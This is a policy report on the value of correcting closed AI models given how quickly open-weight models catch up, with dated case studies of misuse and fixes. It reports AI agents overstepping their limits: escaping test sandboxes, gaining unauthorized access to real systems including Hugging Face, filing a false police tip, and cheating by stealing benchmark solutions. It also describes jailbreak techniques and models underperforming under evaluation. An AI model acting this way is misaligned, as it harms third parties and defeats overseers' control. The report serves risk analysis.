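# How much the ability to patch a closed AI model is worth when open models catch up within months

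## What can and cannot be undone after a closed model is released

A closed AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, stays on its developer's computers or a cloud partner's, and other people can use it only through a service. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

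If something goes wrong after release, the developer of a closed model can change it, restrict it or switch it off, but nobody can do that to every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. This is one of the main arguments for keeping the most capable models closed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's level of danger, relies largely on it to argue against publishing the weights of top-tier systems. But so far, open-weight models have reached the abilities of closed models after a delay. Once that happens, a developer can remove a dangerous ability from its own product, but a misuser can get the same ability by downloading an open-weight model. So the power to fix a closed model is worth something, but how much depends partly on models that the developer does not control.

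### What a developer gives up with the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access to a model. At the most closed level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. The next levels are chat applications, programming interfaces that let other software send requests, and interfaces that let customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data. The most open levels offer downloadable weights, with or without the training code and data. The step from fine-tuning over an interface to downloading the weights determines what a developer can take back.

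Some of the safeguards that limit misuse of a model are part of its weights, as when a developer trains it to decline dangerous requests. Others operate outside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each exchange for signs of misuse, such as an attempted cyberattack, and block the answer if they find any. Anthropic also searches past usage for patterns of misuse. An ordinary customer who wants to misuse such a model has to get past all these safeguards with little more than the wording of a request. A technique for doing so is called a jailbreak. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that enough fine-tuning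 can also undo the safeguards inside any model.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, contains a short list of what a developer loses by publishing weights:

- Detecting and disrupting misuse. Requests to a closed model pass through servers where the developer can examine them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person running downloaded weights on a private machine sends the developer nothing.
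- Improving safeguards as weaknesses come to light. The host of a closed model can change it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but as Bengio and colleagues note, it cannot make anyone adopt it.
- Controlling who has access. A closed service can ban an account, cap its usage, or reserve a model for selected customers. Anthropic did the last of these with Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.
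- Withdrawing the model. OpenAI has no way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

AISI describes the loss as permanent. That is right about determined misusers but slightly too strong about everyone else. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people get open-weight models, can take a model down, which stops many casual users from finding it. AISI also counts the loss among the attractions of open weights, because a provider cannot alter or retire a model that somebody has built a product on.

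The safeguards that ship with open weights are often weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times. Another Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

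### Why problems turn up after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early study of how AI companies might respond to dangers in released models, gives two reasons why developers will still need to fix some problems after testing. Testers miss some dangers that are already there, and others arise later, when people find ways to make a model already in use do more.

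Testers miss things partly because the space of possible uses is so large. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that merely putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. They also describe experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. A more mundane reason is budget. AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) produce text as they go, counted in small units called tokens, and testers cap the number of tokens to keep costs down. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows what the cap can hide. About 8% of the tasks in its hacking suite fell to a model only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. One exercise, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, defeated every model until AISI allowed at least 30 million. A score that is still rising when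 the tokens run out is a lower bound on what the model can do, and a misuser with more money than the tester may go past it. (This isn't true everywhere. On a set of health questions, extra tokens made no difference.)

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the limits of governing AI model by model, sorts the causes of dangers that arise after a model's release into three groups: more computing power at the time of use, better software around the model, and special assets such as classified data. Google's Big Sleep is an example of the second. It combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Building such a system costs far less than training a model, and once the method is public, anyone can reuse it.

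A developer might test an open model honestly, publish it, and find a year later that cheaper computing and better tools have made it dangerous, even though its weights haven't changed. With a closed model, the developer can respond. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. Users discover that this makes autonomous agents practical, and some of them run a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company then restores the old limit for all but a few safety-critical customers. O'Brien and colleagues restricted their scheme to models whose access the developer still controls, because they considered such limits largely unenforceable on downloaded models.

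### Three things "reversible" can mean

People often call a closed release reversible and an open one irreversible. This fairly describes what the developer can do, but it treats three claims as one.

In the narrowest sense, a release can be undone if the developer can still change the model. This is true of closed releases almost by definition, as long as nobody else has the weights.

A much stronger claim is that a fix can remove a capability from the world, so that nobody can get it anywhere. With a closed model, this can be true for a while if no other publicly available model can do the same dangerous thing and the developer blocks that use effectively. But the outcome depends on every other model people can use, and the developer controls only its own. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related idea, "marginal risk", which is the extra danger that an open release adds beyond what existing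 models and other technologies already pose. Similarly, the benefit of a fix is the difference between what misusers could do with the unfixed model and what they can still do with the best alternative. Bengio and colleagues also point out that many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. The same applies to fixes, so "somebody else already offers this" is a weaker excuse the more often developers use it.

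The third claim is that harm already done can be repaired. Controlling the model lets the developer stop further harm, but it does very little to repair past harm. It cannot make stolen records secret again or bring back the dead. Where repair is possible, it usually falls to other people. Bengio and colleagues list some of the means, including offline backups from which a company can rebuild its computers after a cyberattack, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics for use after a biological attack. They found little evidence on how well such measures work against harms from AI.

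### From release to the arrival of an open equivalent

Suppose a developer releases a closed model with a dangerous ability that testing did not reveal. A customer later works out how to use it and does harm. The developer learns of the problem after that, perhaps from its own monitoring or from news reports. The time from release until the developer learns of the problem is the discovery time. The time from then until a fix is working for all users is the fix time. Eventually another developer publishes the weights of a model with similar ability. The time from the original release to that publication is the catch-up lag, which differs between capabilities.

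A fix to a closed model does not undo harm already done. It has its full effect until an open-weight model catches up, because the misusers it stops have no equally capable open model to use. After that, they can switch to the open-weight model and carry on. Open models start catching up on the day of release, so a developer that is slow to notice a problem loses the time in which a fix would have helped most. Ideally, the developer finds the problem before any misuser does. But if the open-weight model arrives before anyone notices the problem, the fix stops only people who don't bother to switch.

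Besides allowing time to fix the model, the delay before open models catch up gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time. While only a closed model has a new hacking skill, defenders with access to that model can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can have the same skill without safeguards.

Three events can end the developer's period of control early. Ordinarily, open-weight developers catch up through their own research, which requires no wrongdoing. Someone can also distill the closed model by training another model on its outputs, so that the new model gains some of the same abilities. Distillation requires access to the service but not to the weights, and it can make an open equivalent available sooner. Finally, someone can steal the weights. The thief then has the model itself and doesn't need to wait for a similar one, and Bengio and colleagues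 warn that the stolen model may come without any of the safeguards. In all three cases the developer can still change or shut down its own service, but it can no longer be sure that doing so keeps the ability from people who would misuse it.

### Spreading capabilities and model-specific faults

How much this matters depends on what has gone wrong. Some problems are spreading capabilities, which are abilities that other developers' models are likely to gain as they improve. Others are faults of a particular model or product, which rival models do not acquire merely by becoming as capable.

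Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws is a spreading capability. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that Anthropic's team described this skill in Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, as an unintended by-product of general gains in reasoning about code and working autonomously. In one internal test on open-source software, the best result from the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was a single crash of middling severity, while Mythos Preview took full control of the program's execution on ten separate, fully patched targets. Every AI company wants better coding models, so other companies' models will presumably gain the same skill.

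The brief withdrawal of Fable 5 shows why patching one model may not keep a capability from attackers. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that led Anthropic to suspend access for all users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the model returned on July 1. But when Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was disputing the need for the withdrawal. If the result is right, though, attackers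 could still get the same capabilities from other models while Fable 5 was offline.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the measured results looked good and the company went ahead. It completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

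No rival was going to develop that fault just by getting better at coding or mathematics. A rival could repeat OpenAI's mistake with user ratings, but that would be a new fault, and a closed developer could undo it the same way. Nobody could download the bad update and keep using it after OpenAI restored the old version, so in this case changing the model also came close to eliminating the problem everywhere. It did not undo whatever people had done on the model's advice over those few days.

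It can be hard to tell whether a jailbreak exploits a flaw in one model or one that several models share. Bengio and colleagues point out that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, and that attackers can study an open-weight model unmonitored to find weaknesses in a similar closed one.

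## How a developer changes, restricts or withdraws a closed model

A developer that learns of a problem in its closed model has many options short of switching the model off. *Deployment corrections*, the early study by O'Brien and colleagues, describes a range of responses. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), lists them: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, limiting its features or what customers may use it for, and finally shutting it down. A developer can combine these. To use any of them in time, it has to log and monitor what the model does, and decide in advance how bad things must get before it acts.

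Corrections generally take less time when they change less of the system. Companies rarely publish how long their fixes take, but there are good public dates for two cases, OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5.

### Bans, filters and limits around the model

The quickest correction is to ban an account. This changes who can reach the model and nothing else, and once the developer has picked the account it takes minutes. Honest customers lose nothing unless the developer bans one of them by mistake. The weakness is that the same person can come back under another name or with a stolen account. (Developers also ban accounts that collect a model's outputs in order to train a rival.)

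Changing a filter or the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, affects every user at once. A developer can release a new system prompt the same day, but a new classifier takes longer because the developer has to gather examples of the misuse, train the classifier on them and check how much ordinary work it blocks. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 in at most 22 days, the time between the model's release and its return. Anthropic presumably spent some of that time dealing with the government, so the technical work may have been quicker.

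AI agents act through tools, such as a web browser or a program for running commands, and a developer can remove a tool without changing the model. In October 2026, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and reached data that a site had put behind a fee or an access token. US government agencies ran some of the websites, but Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Web access will stay off until the company can be sure of controlling its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet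 sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

This decision didn't change Claude's weights or, presumably, its tendency to work around restrictions. It only took away the live websites where Claude could do so. The measure is therefore fast and fairly dependable for the tests it covers, but it does nothing about the same behavior elsewhere. It also stops testers from watching how an agent behaves on real websites, and a simulated site may not bring out the same conduct.

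Limiting a tool is a weaker restriction than removing access to it. In another group of the October cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Even removing access works only if somebody has set up the test environment correctly. That summer, Anthropic searched the transcripts of recent evaluations and found that models had made use of various misconfigured environments, although none of this compromised an outside system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

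Reserving a model for vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, is slower if the developer does it carefully. The developer can shut out the general public quickly, but someone then has to decide who gets back in and on what evidence. Everyone who doesn't qualify or never applies loses access, including people with good uses for the model. Vetting an organization also does not vet each of its employees or protect their passwords. Misuse by an employee or a stolen password matters more if, as with Mythos 5, the vetted customers get a version with fewer safeguards.

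### Restoring an earlier version

If an update caused the problem, the developer can restore the previous version. By OpenAI's account, it did this within days of releasing the flattering GPT-4o update, which began rolling out on Thursday, April 24, 2025. After two days of monitoring early use and user feedback, the company had concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. Restoring the old version took from Monday until Tuesday, April 29, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users got the old version first, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

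The discovery time was about three days, counting from the start of the rollout, and the fix time was about two. OpenAI could move this fast because it still had the old version ready to run and did not need to know what had gone wrong with the new one. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It pointed to a combination of changes only in its fuller account of May 2. If OpenAI had tried to repair the new version instead, users would have had to wait for at least some of that diagnosis.

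This correction of a model-specific fault was about as good as one can expect. Users lost any improvements the update had made, which were meant to include better use of memory and fresher data. The remaining damage came from the five days before the fix was complete. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a brief fault could reach a very large number of people.

A rollback works less well on a spreading capability, such as Mythos Preview's hacking skill. An earlier Claude model would be less dangerous but also worse at the programming that customers pay for. OpenAI's rollback didn't involve this tradeoff, because few people probably needed the flattery it removed.

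### Retraining and withdrawal

Retraining changes a model's weights. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it further on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own answers with a set of reward signals. By the end of April 2025, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. A company in a hurry could presumably go faster than this release schedule, but training a new model from scratch takes months.

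Retraining can change what a model tends to do, so the developer depends less on filters outside the model to catch bad requests and answers. But it can also break something else. The flattery in GPT-4o came from a routine round of retraining, so a developer that repairs a model this way has to test it all over again. And a model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request can usually still carry it out, and a well-chosen prompt may get it to do so.

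Withdrawal comes last mainly because developers put it off. Technically, it can be very fast. Anthropic, for example, suspended Fable 5 for everyone within days of releasing it. Withdrawal is also the most complete correction for the withdrawn model, since a model that isn't running can't be jailbroken. But every legitimate customer loses access, including companies whose products depend on the model.

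Users can object strongly even to a planned retirement. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many people complained that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days.

### Why most fixes are partial

People still defeat the safeguards of closed models, and a little arithmetic shows why even a good filter doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that each attempt by an attacker has a 1% chance of getting through, about as in Anthropic's figure for the new Fable 5 classifier, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then $1 - 0.99^n$, which passes one half at 69 attempts. Now suppose the developer also bans any account after five attempts. The attacker has about a 5% chance per account and needs 14 accounts for even odds. So a filter and a ban do much more together than either does alone,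 but a patient attacker may still succeed. (Real attempts aren't independent. A wording that fails once will probably fail again, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than these figures suggest.)

The developer can make the filter stricter, but it will then block more legitimate requests. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, 100 of them attempts at misuse, and its filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It would turn away about 5,000 legitimate requests a day to stop at most 100 bad ones. In cybersecurity the two kinds of request can look almost identical, because anyone who wants to repair a flaw has to find it first.

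Developers often keep several versions of a model running, because a business that has tested its software with one version may not want to switch to another that might behave differently and break its product. If a fix reaches only the newest version, a misuser can choose an older one, so the fix time continues until the developer has corrected or retired every older version.

A company may also not want to act. O'Brien and colleagues write that corrections can harm the company that makes them and that companies face coordination problems. If only one firm withdraws a model, its customers may move to a rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. OpenAI faced a milder version of this pressure when it launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers'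 doubts.

A government can force a developer to suspend a model, as the US government did with Fable 5 even though Anthropic thought the suspension unnecessary. A government may also resist a withdrawal if its own agencies use the model, or if it fears falling behind another country. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives a version of that fear as one reason for opposing a halt to AI development, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

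### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties through staged access, which means giving a model to a small group first and widening the group as confidence grows. The first users might be the company's own staff, followed by outside testers, selected customers and eventually the public. If testers find a dangerous ability early, the developer has fewer accounts to watch and no large customer base to disappoint, and it may be able to finish a fix before wide release.

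In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei said the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Staff from outside organizations, including the AI evaluator METR, now work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access to models as employees.

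Some news reports conflated this release pause with a separate decision in the same essay, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. The training delay postpones a model that does not exist yet, and Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current models remain available. The release pause applies to models that are further along, and it has no fixed end date but lasts until the classifiers are good enough. It covers only general release, so selected users could in principle still have access in the meantime.

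Holding back a model costs money, and Anthropic had more reason than usual to care because it had completed a record stock market debut, raising $81 billion, eleven days before the announcement, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares nevertheless rose on the news, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate such pauses, since share prices move for many reasons and investors might react differently to a pause of months.

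The release pause fits a broader change in how developers plan for danger. O'Brien and colleagues began with a model already in use and divided the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. No single scheme seems to have replaced theirs, but developers have taken parts of it into wider frameworks that put more weight on what must be in place before release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the strength of safeguards to what a model can do. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic also still plans for correction after release. The appendix to one of its risk reports has several sections on monitoring and about a page on response. OpenAI tests its most advanced models before launch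 for whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and after the GPT-4o episode it promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch too.

How well staged access works depends on what people at each stage look for and how often faults appear. OpenAI had tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users, and their reactions counted in its favor because people tend to like flattery. The company has since said that it will sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers use a model before launch and comment on it directly. That might have helped with sycophancy, which a user can notice in a single conversation, but a small trial is likely to miss rarer faults. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it. If 500 million weekly users each had just one conversation, the fault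 would appear about 500 times a week.

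## Harm done before the problem is discovered

Bans, filters, rollbacks and withdrawals affect only requests made after them. So the amount of harm a fix can't prevent depends on how long the developer takes to notice the problem and whether the harm can continue without the model.

### Harm that stops and harm that persists

Suppose a gang runs a romance scam and uses a closed model to write to victims and answer their replies. If the developer bans the gang's account, the conversations stop, at least until the gang finds another model or writes the messages itself. Until then victims lose no more money, but they don't get back what they have already sent.

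Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking group that did some harm a ban could stop and some that would continue after it. The group had thirteen AI agents collecting material on a schedule from websites that included US military and government sites. Banning the accounts stopped those agents to the extent that they ran on Claude. But the group had also used Claude to search for flaws in network equipment, and one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. It kept its working exploits in a private collection. The group still knows about those flaws and can use them without Claude until the manufacturers find and repair them.

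Much of the lasting harm in the report is stolen data. Russian-speaking spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa, and criminals took millions of payment card records from a technology company. A government can't reissue identities as easily as a bank can replace cards. In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, then built a dark-web service that let users search by name for people linked to a political movement. If someone uses it to find and hurt one of them, changing Claude afterward won't undo the injury.

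Finished software also keeps working after the account used to make it is banned. The same hacktivist planted hidden programs on victims' websites and tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring back the infection. The Chinese-speaking group saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that its agents could resume their work. A ban doesn't delete these files, and the group could presumably give them to another model.

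Some persistent harm lasts only until the victim learns of it. A thief can use a stolen password until its owner changes it, and a hidden program works until someone removes it. Early discovery therefore helps even when the developer can do nothing more about its own model, because the developer can warn the people affected.

### One hacker and 14 companies

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare newsletter, describes a low-skilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He ran more than 1,000 sessions with the two models' coding agents, during which GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

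The evidence comes from OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. A friend of the research group found that a hacker had broken into a server and was using it to attack others. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the hacker's working directory, which held the AI agents' full session logs. The logs show that on February 2, 2026, the hacker broke into a computer where a software developer was using Claude for ordinary web design. Two weeks later, he copied the developer's whole Claude setup to his own server. The friend contacted OALABS in June.

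About four months passed between the earliest dated attack and the discovery that made the case public. Anthropic and OpenAI may not have taken the same time to discover it, since either company might have noticed something earlier or learned of the campaign only when OALABS published. A policy flag alone doesn't count as discovery, because somebody has to connect the flags to one person and realize that he is attacking real companies. With only ten flags in four months, the developers had very little to connect. The hacker had also taken over a setup with a history of harmless work, which may have made his activity look less suspicious.

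The delay probably mattered a great deal to the victims. If the 14 break-ins were evenly spaced, the hacker broke into a company about every nine days, and a developer that stopped him with a ban after a month would have spared roughly 11 of the 14 companies. The ban would have come too late to keep the data of the other three or so private. The even spacing is an assumption, and a hacker who is learning as he goes may well do more damage later.

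### Incidents during developers' own tests

Three incidents from 2026 suggest that a developer can take weeks or months to find problems even in its own tests. Problems should be easiest to find there, because the developer sets the tasks and can keep every transcript.

On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude wrote on the tip form, "I may have information regarding this case," although it had none. The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The 81 days include any time Anthropic spent investigating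 before it contacted them.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to an investigator. The harm was small, as in the other cases Anthropic reported that October, but this was because the police site marked the tip as spam, which Anthropic did not control. If a detective had spent August following up the tip, changing Claude in October would not have recovered that time.

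Another incident went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude, during hacking tests, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, which the company found only in August, while preparing material for METR. These contained a fourth case, from January, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months.

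### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious of these incidents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, and the models were apparently trying to cheat by stealing the solutions. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

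OpenAI had several warnings, according to its technical report on the incident. By May 26, agents in training had reached the internet through a flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and they were using the server to leave one another messages. An internal team saw some of this around the same time. Responders traced a June 27 security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' traffic had knocked the server offline, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

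For practical purposes, a company has discovered a problem when someone who can stop it understands what is happening, and by that standard OpenAI was late. Some of its employees had seen agents getting out by late May, but the managers responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand what the message board meant in early July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

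The agents got their first data out of Hugging Face's production systems early on July 11. Once they could run commands there, they went from one machine to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports roughly 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, 44% of them on July 11. Even a weekly review of the logs might not have caught the intrusion until it was over.

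Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. The attack's last recorded action came on July 13, after Hugging Face staff had cut network access. On July 19, more than 11 days after the agents had returned to the internet, OpenAI got the alert that led it to the cause. It began stopping the tests within six hours and worked out the link to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family that it had missed.

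Much of the damage could be repaired, mostly by the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or with the software it publishes. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected to the hacking tests, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

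Replacing a credential doesn't make copied data private again. The agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and some private data had passed through public pages on the site, where a stranger could in principle have copied it. Hugging Face was lucky that the agents' owner was a company willing to cooperate.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Even if OpenAI had switched off the first research model on July 13, this material would still have been there for the next model to find.

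### How long discovery takes

Few figures on discovery time have been published. Anthropic's misuse report describes in detail what attackers did but rarely gives dates for when they started and when the company noticed. It gives rough lengths for two campaigns, which are some indication of how long an attacker can continue. The table lists these alongside the incidents with clearer dates.

| Case | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
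|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Start of rollout, April 24, 2025 | OpenAI's conclusion that the model was misbehaving, April 27 | 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Return to the internet, July 8, 2026 | OpenAI's alert, July 19 | 11 days |
| Data thieves using a victim's Claude access key | First use of the key | Last use | About 3 weeks |
| Hacktivist using stolen access keys | Start of campaign, spring 2026 | End of campaign | About 1 month |
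| False tip to Philadelphia police | Tip, July 18, 2026 | Notice to police, October 7 | 81 days |
| Hacker who breached 14 companies | First dated break-in, February 2, 2026 | Discovery by a server's owner, June | About 4 months |
| Claude's unauthorized access during a test | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

These seven cases include both accidents and crimes, so their average delay would mean very little. The shortest delay was for a fault that hundreds of millions of people could see. But hardly anyone else can see misuse by a single customer, and that customer has good reason to hide it.

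The reported delays are also probably too short, because they leave out cases that nobody has discovered yet. If 100 campaigns begin on January 1, and developers find half of them after one month and the other half after 18 months, a report written in September can include only the first 50. Its average discovery time will be one month, when the true average is nine and a half. This may have affected Anthropic's report, in which the company found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one distillation case. Those models' stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 came out in June and the report stops in August, so it could not include a Fable 5 campaign that took four months to find.

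The known cases also overrepresent careless attackers. The hacker in the OALABS case edited his own résumé on the server he had broken into, which revealed his full name and where he lived. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another operation that used Claude Code and succeeded in more than 900 attacks. Investigators learned of it because the attacker had left a server exposed. Cisco Talos, a security research group, based an entire study on AI chat logs that attackers had left behind. More careful attackers leave less evidence and presumably go undetected for longer.

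The known cases are somewhat biased toward long delays. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and a campaign that has run for months has had more time to become notable. A developer that searches old transcripts, as Anthropic did after its tests went wrong, will also find unusually long delays. But this bias seems unlikely to outweigh the effect of leaving out the cases that nobody has found.

### Finding misuse and telling the victims

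A defender of closed models can reply that slow discovery is much better than none. The provider of a closed service can keep records, search them once it learns what to look for, and tell the people affected. After the fourth unauthorized-access case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious. Anthropic notified everyone affected by the four cases. When people run an open-weight model privately, its developer has no transcripts to search and doesn't know whom to warn.

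The Philadelphia case supports this argument fairly well, since the police had not noticed the tip and learned of it only from Anthropic. Part of the Hugging Face case supports it too. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it could not tell whether the model behind it was closed or open-weight. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) also identified four accounts on other services that its models had used during the attack, and promised to keep notifying the services' owners.

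Monitoring sometimes works early enough to prevent most of the harm. Anthropic removed an account that was producing articles for about 70 fake news sites before the sites had much of an audience. Propaganda takes time to build a readership, so the developer can catch it during production. The developer has much less time to catch data theft. In one case in the same report, attackers used a single stolen access token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

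But outsiders also discover much of the misuse, and they would discover some of it whatever model the attacker used. Hugging Face caught the intruder about six days before OpenAI got its alert. A group that investigates Russian influence tipped off Anthropic about an operation using Claude to write material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A victim's security tools don't depend on who holds the weights, and agents built on open-weight models can also leave logs on a hacked server.

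The developer's advantage is therefore mostly in finding attacks that victims miss and in tracing an attack on one victim to others. It shrinks when attackers use stolen access keys, because their requests then appear to come from an honest customer, and it lasts only while attackers stay on the service. Uren thinks the hacker in the OALABS case could now get the same degree of automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer. If he had, the owner of the hacked server might still have found him, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have had records to search for a fifteenth victim.

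## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and how this is measured

Uren's suggestion that the hacker could have used Qwen 3.6 concerns one model and one kind of work. How soon misusers in general can switch to an open-weight model depends on how far those models trail closed ones, and published estimates of that lag range from about two months to ten. The estimates differ partly because open-weight models catch up faster at some tasks than at others, but much of the difference comes from how people measure the lag.

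### Counting the days

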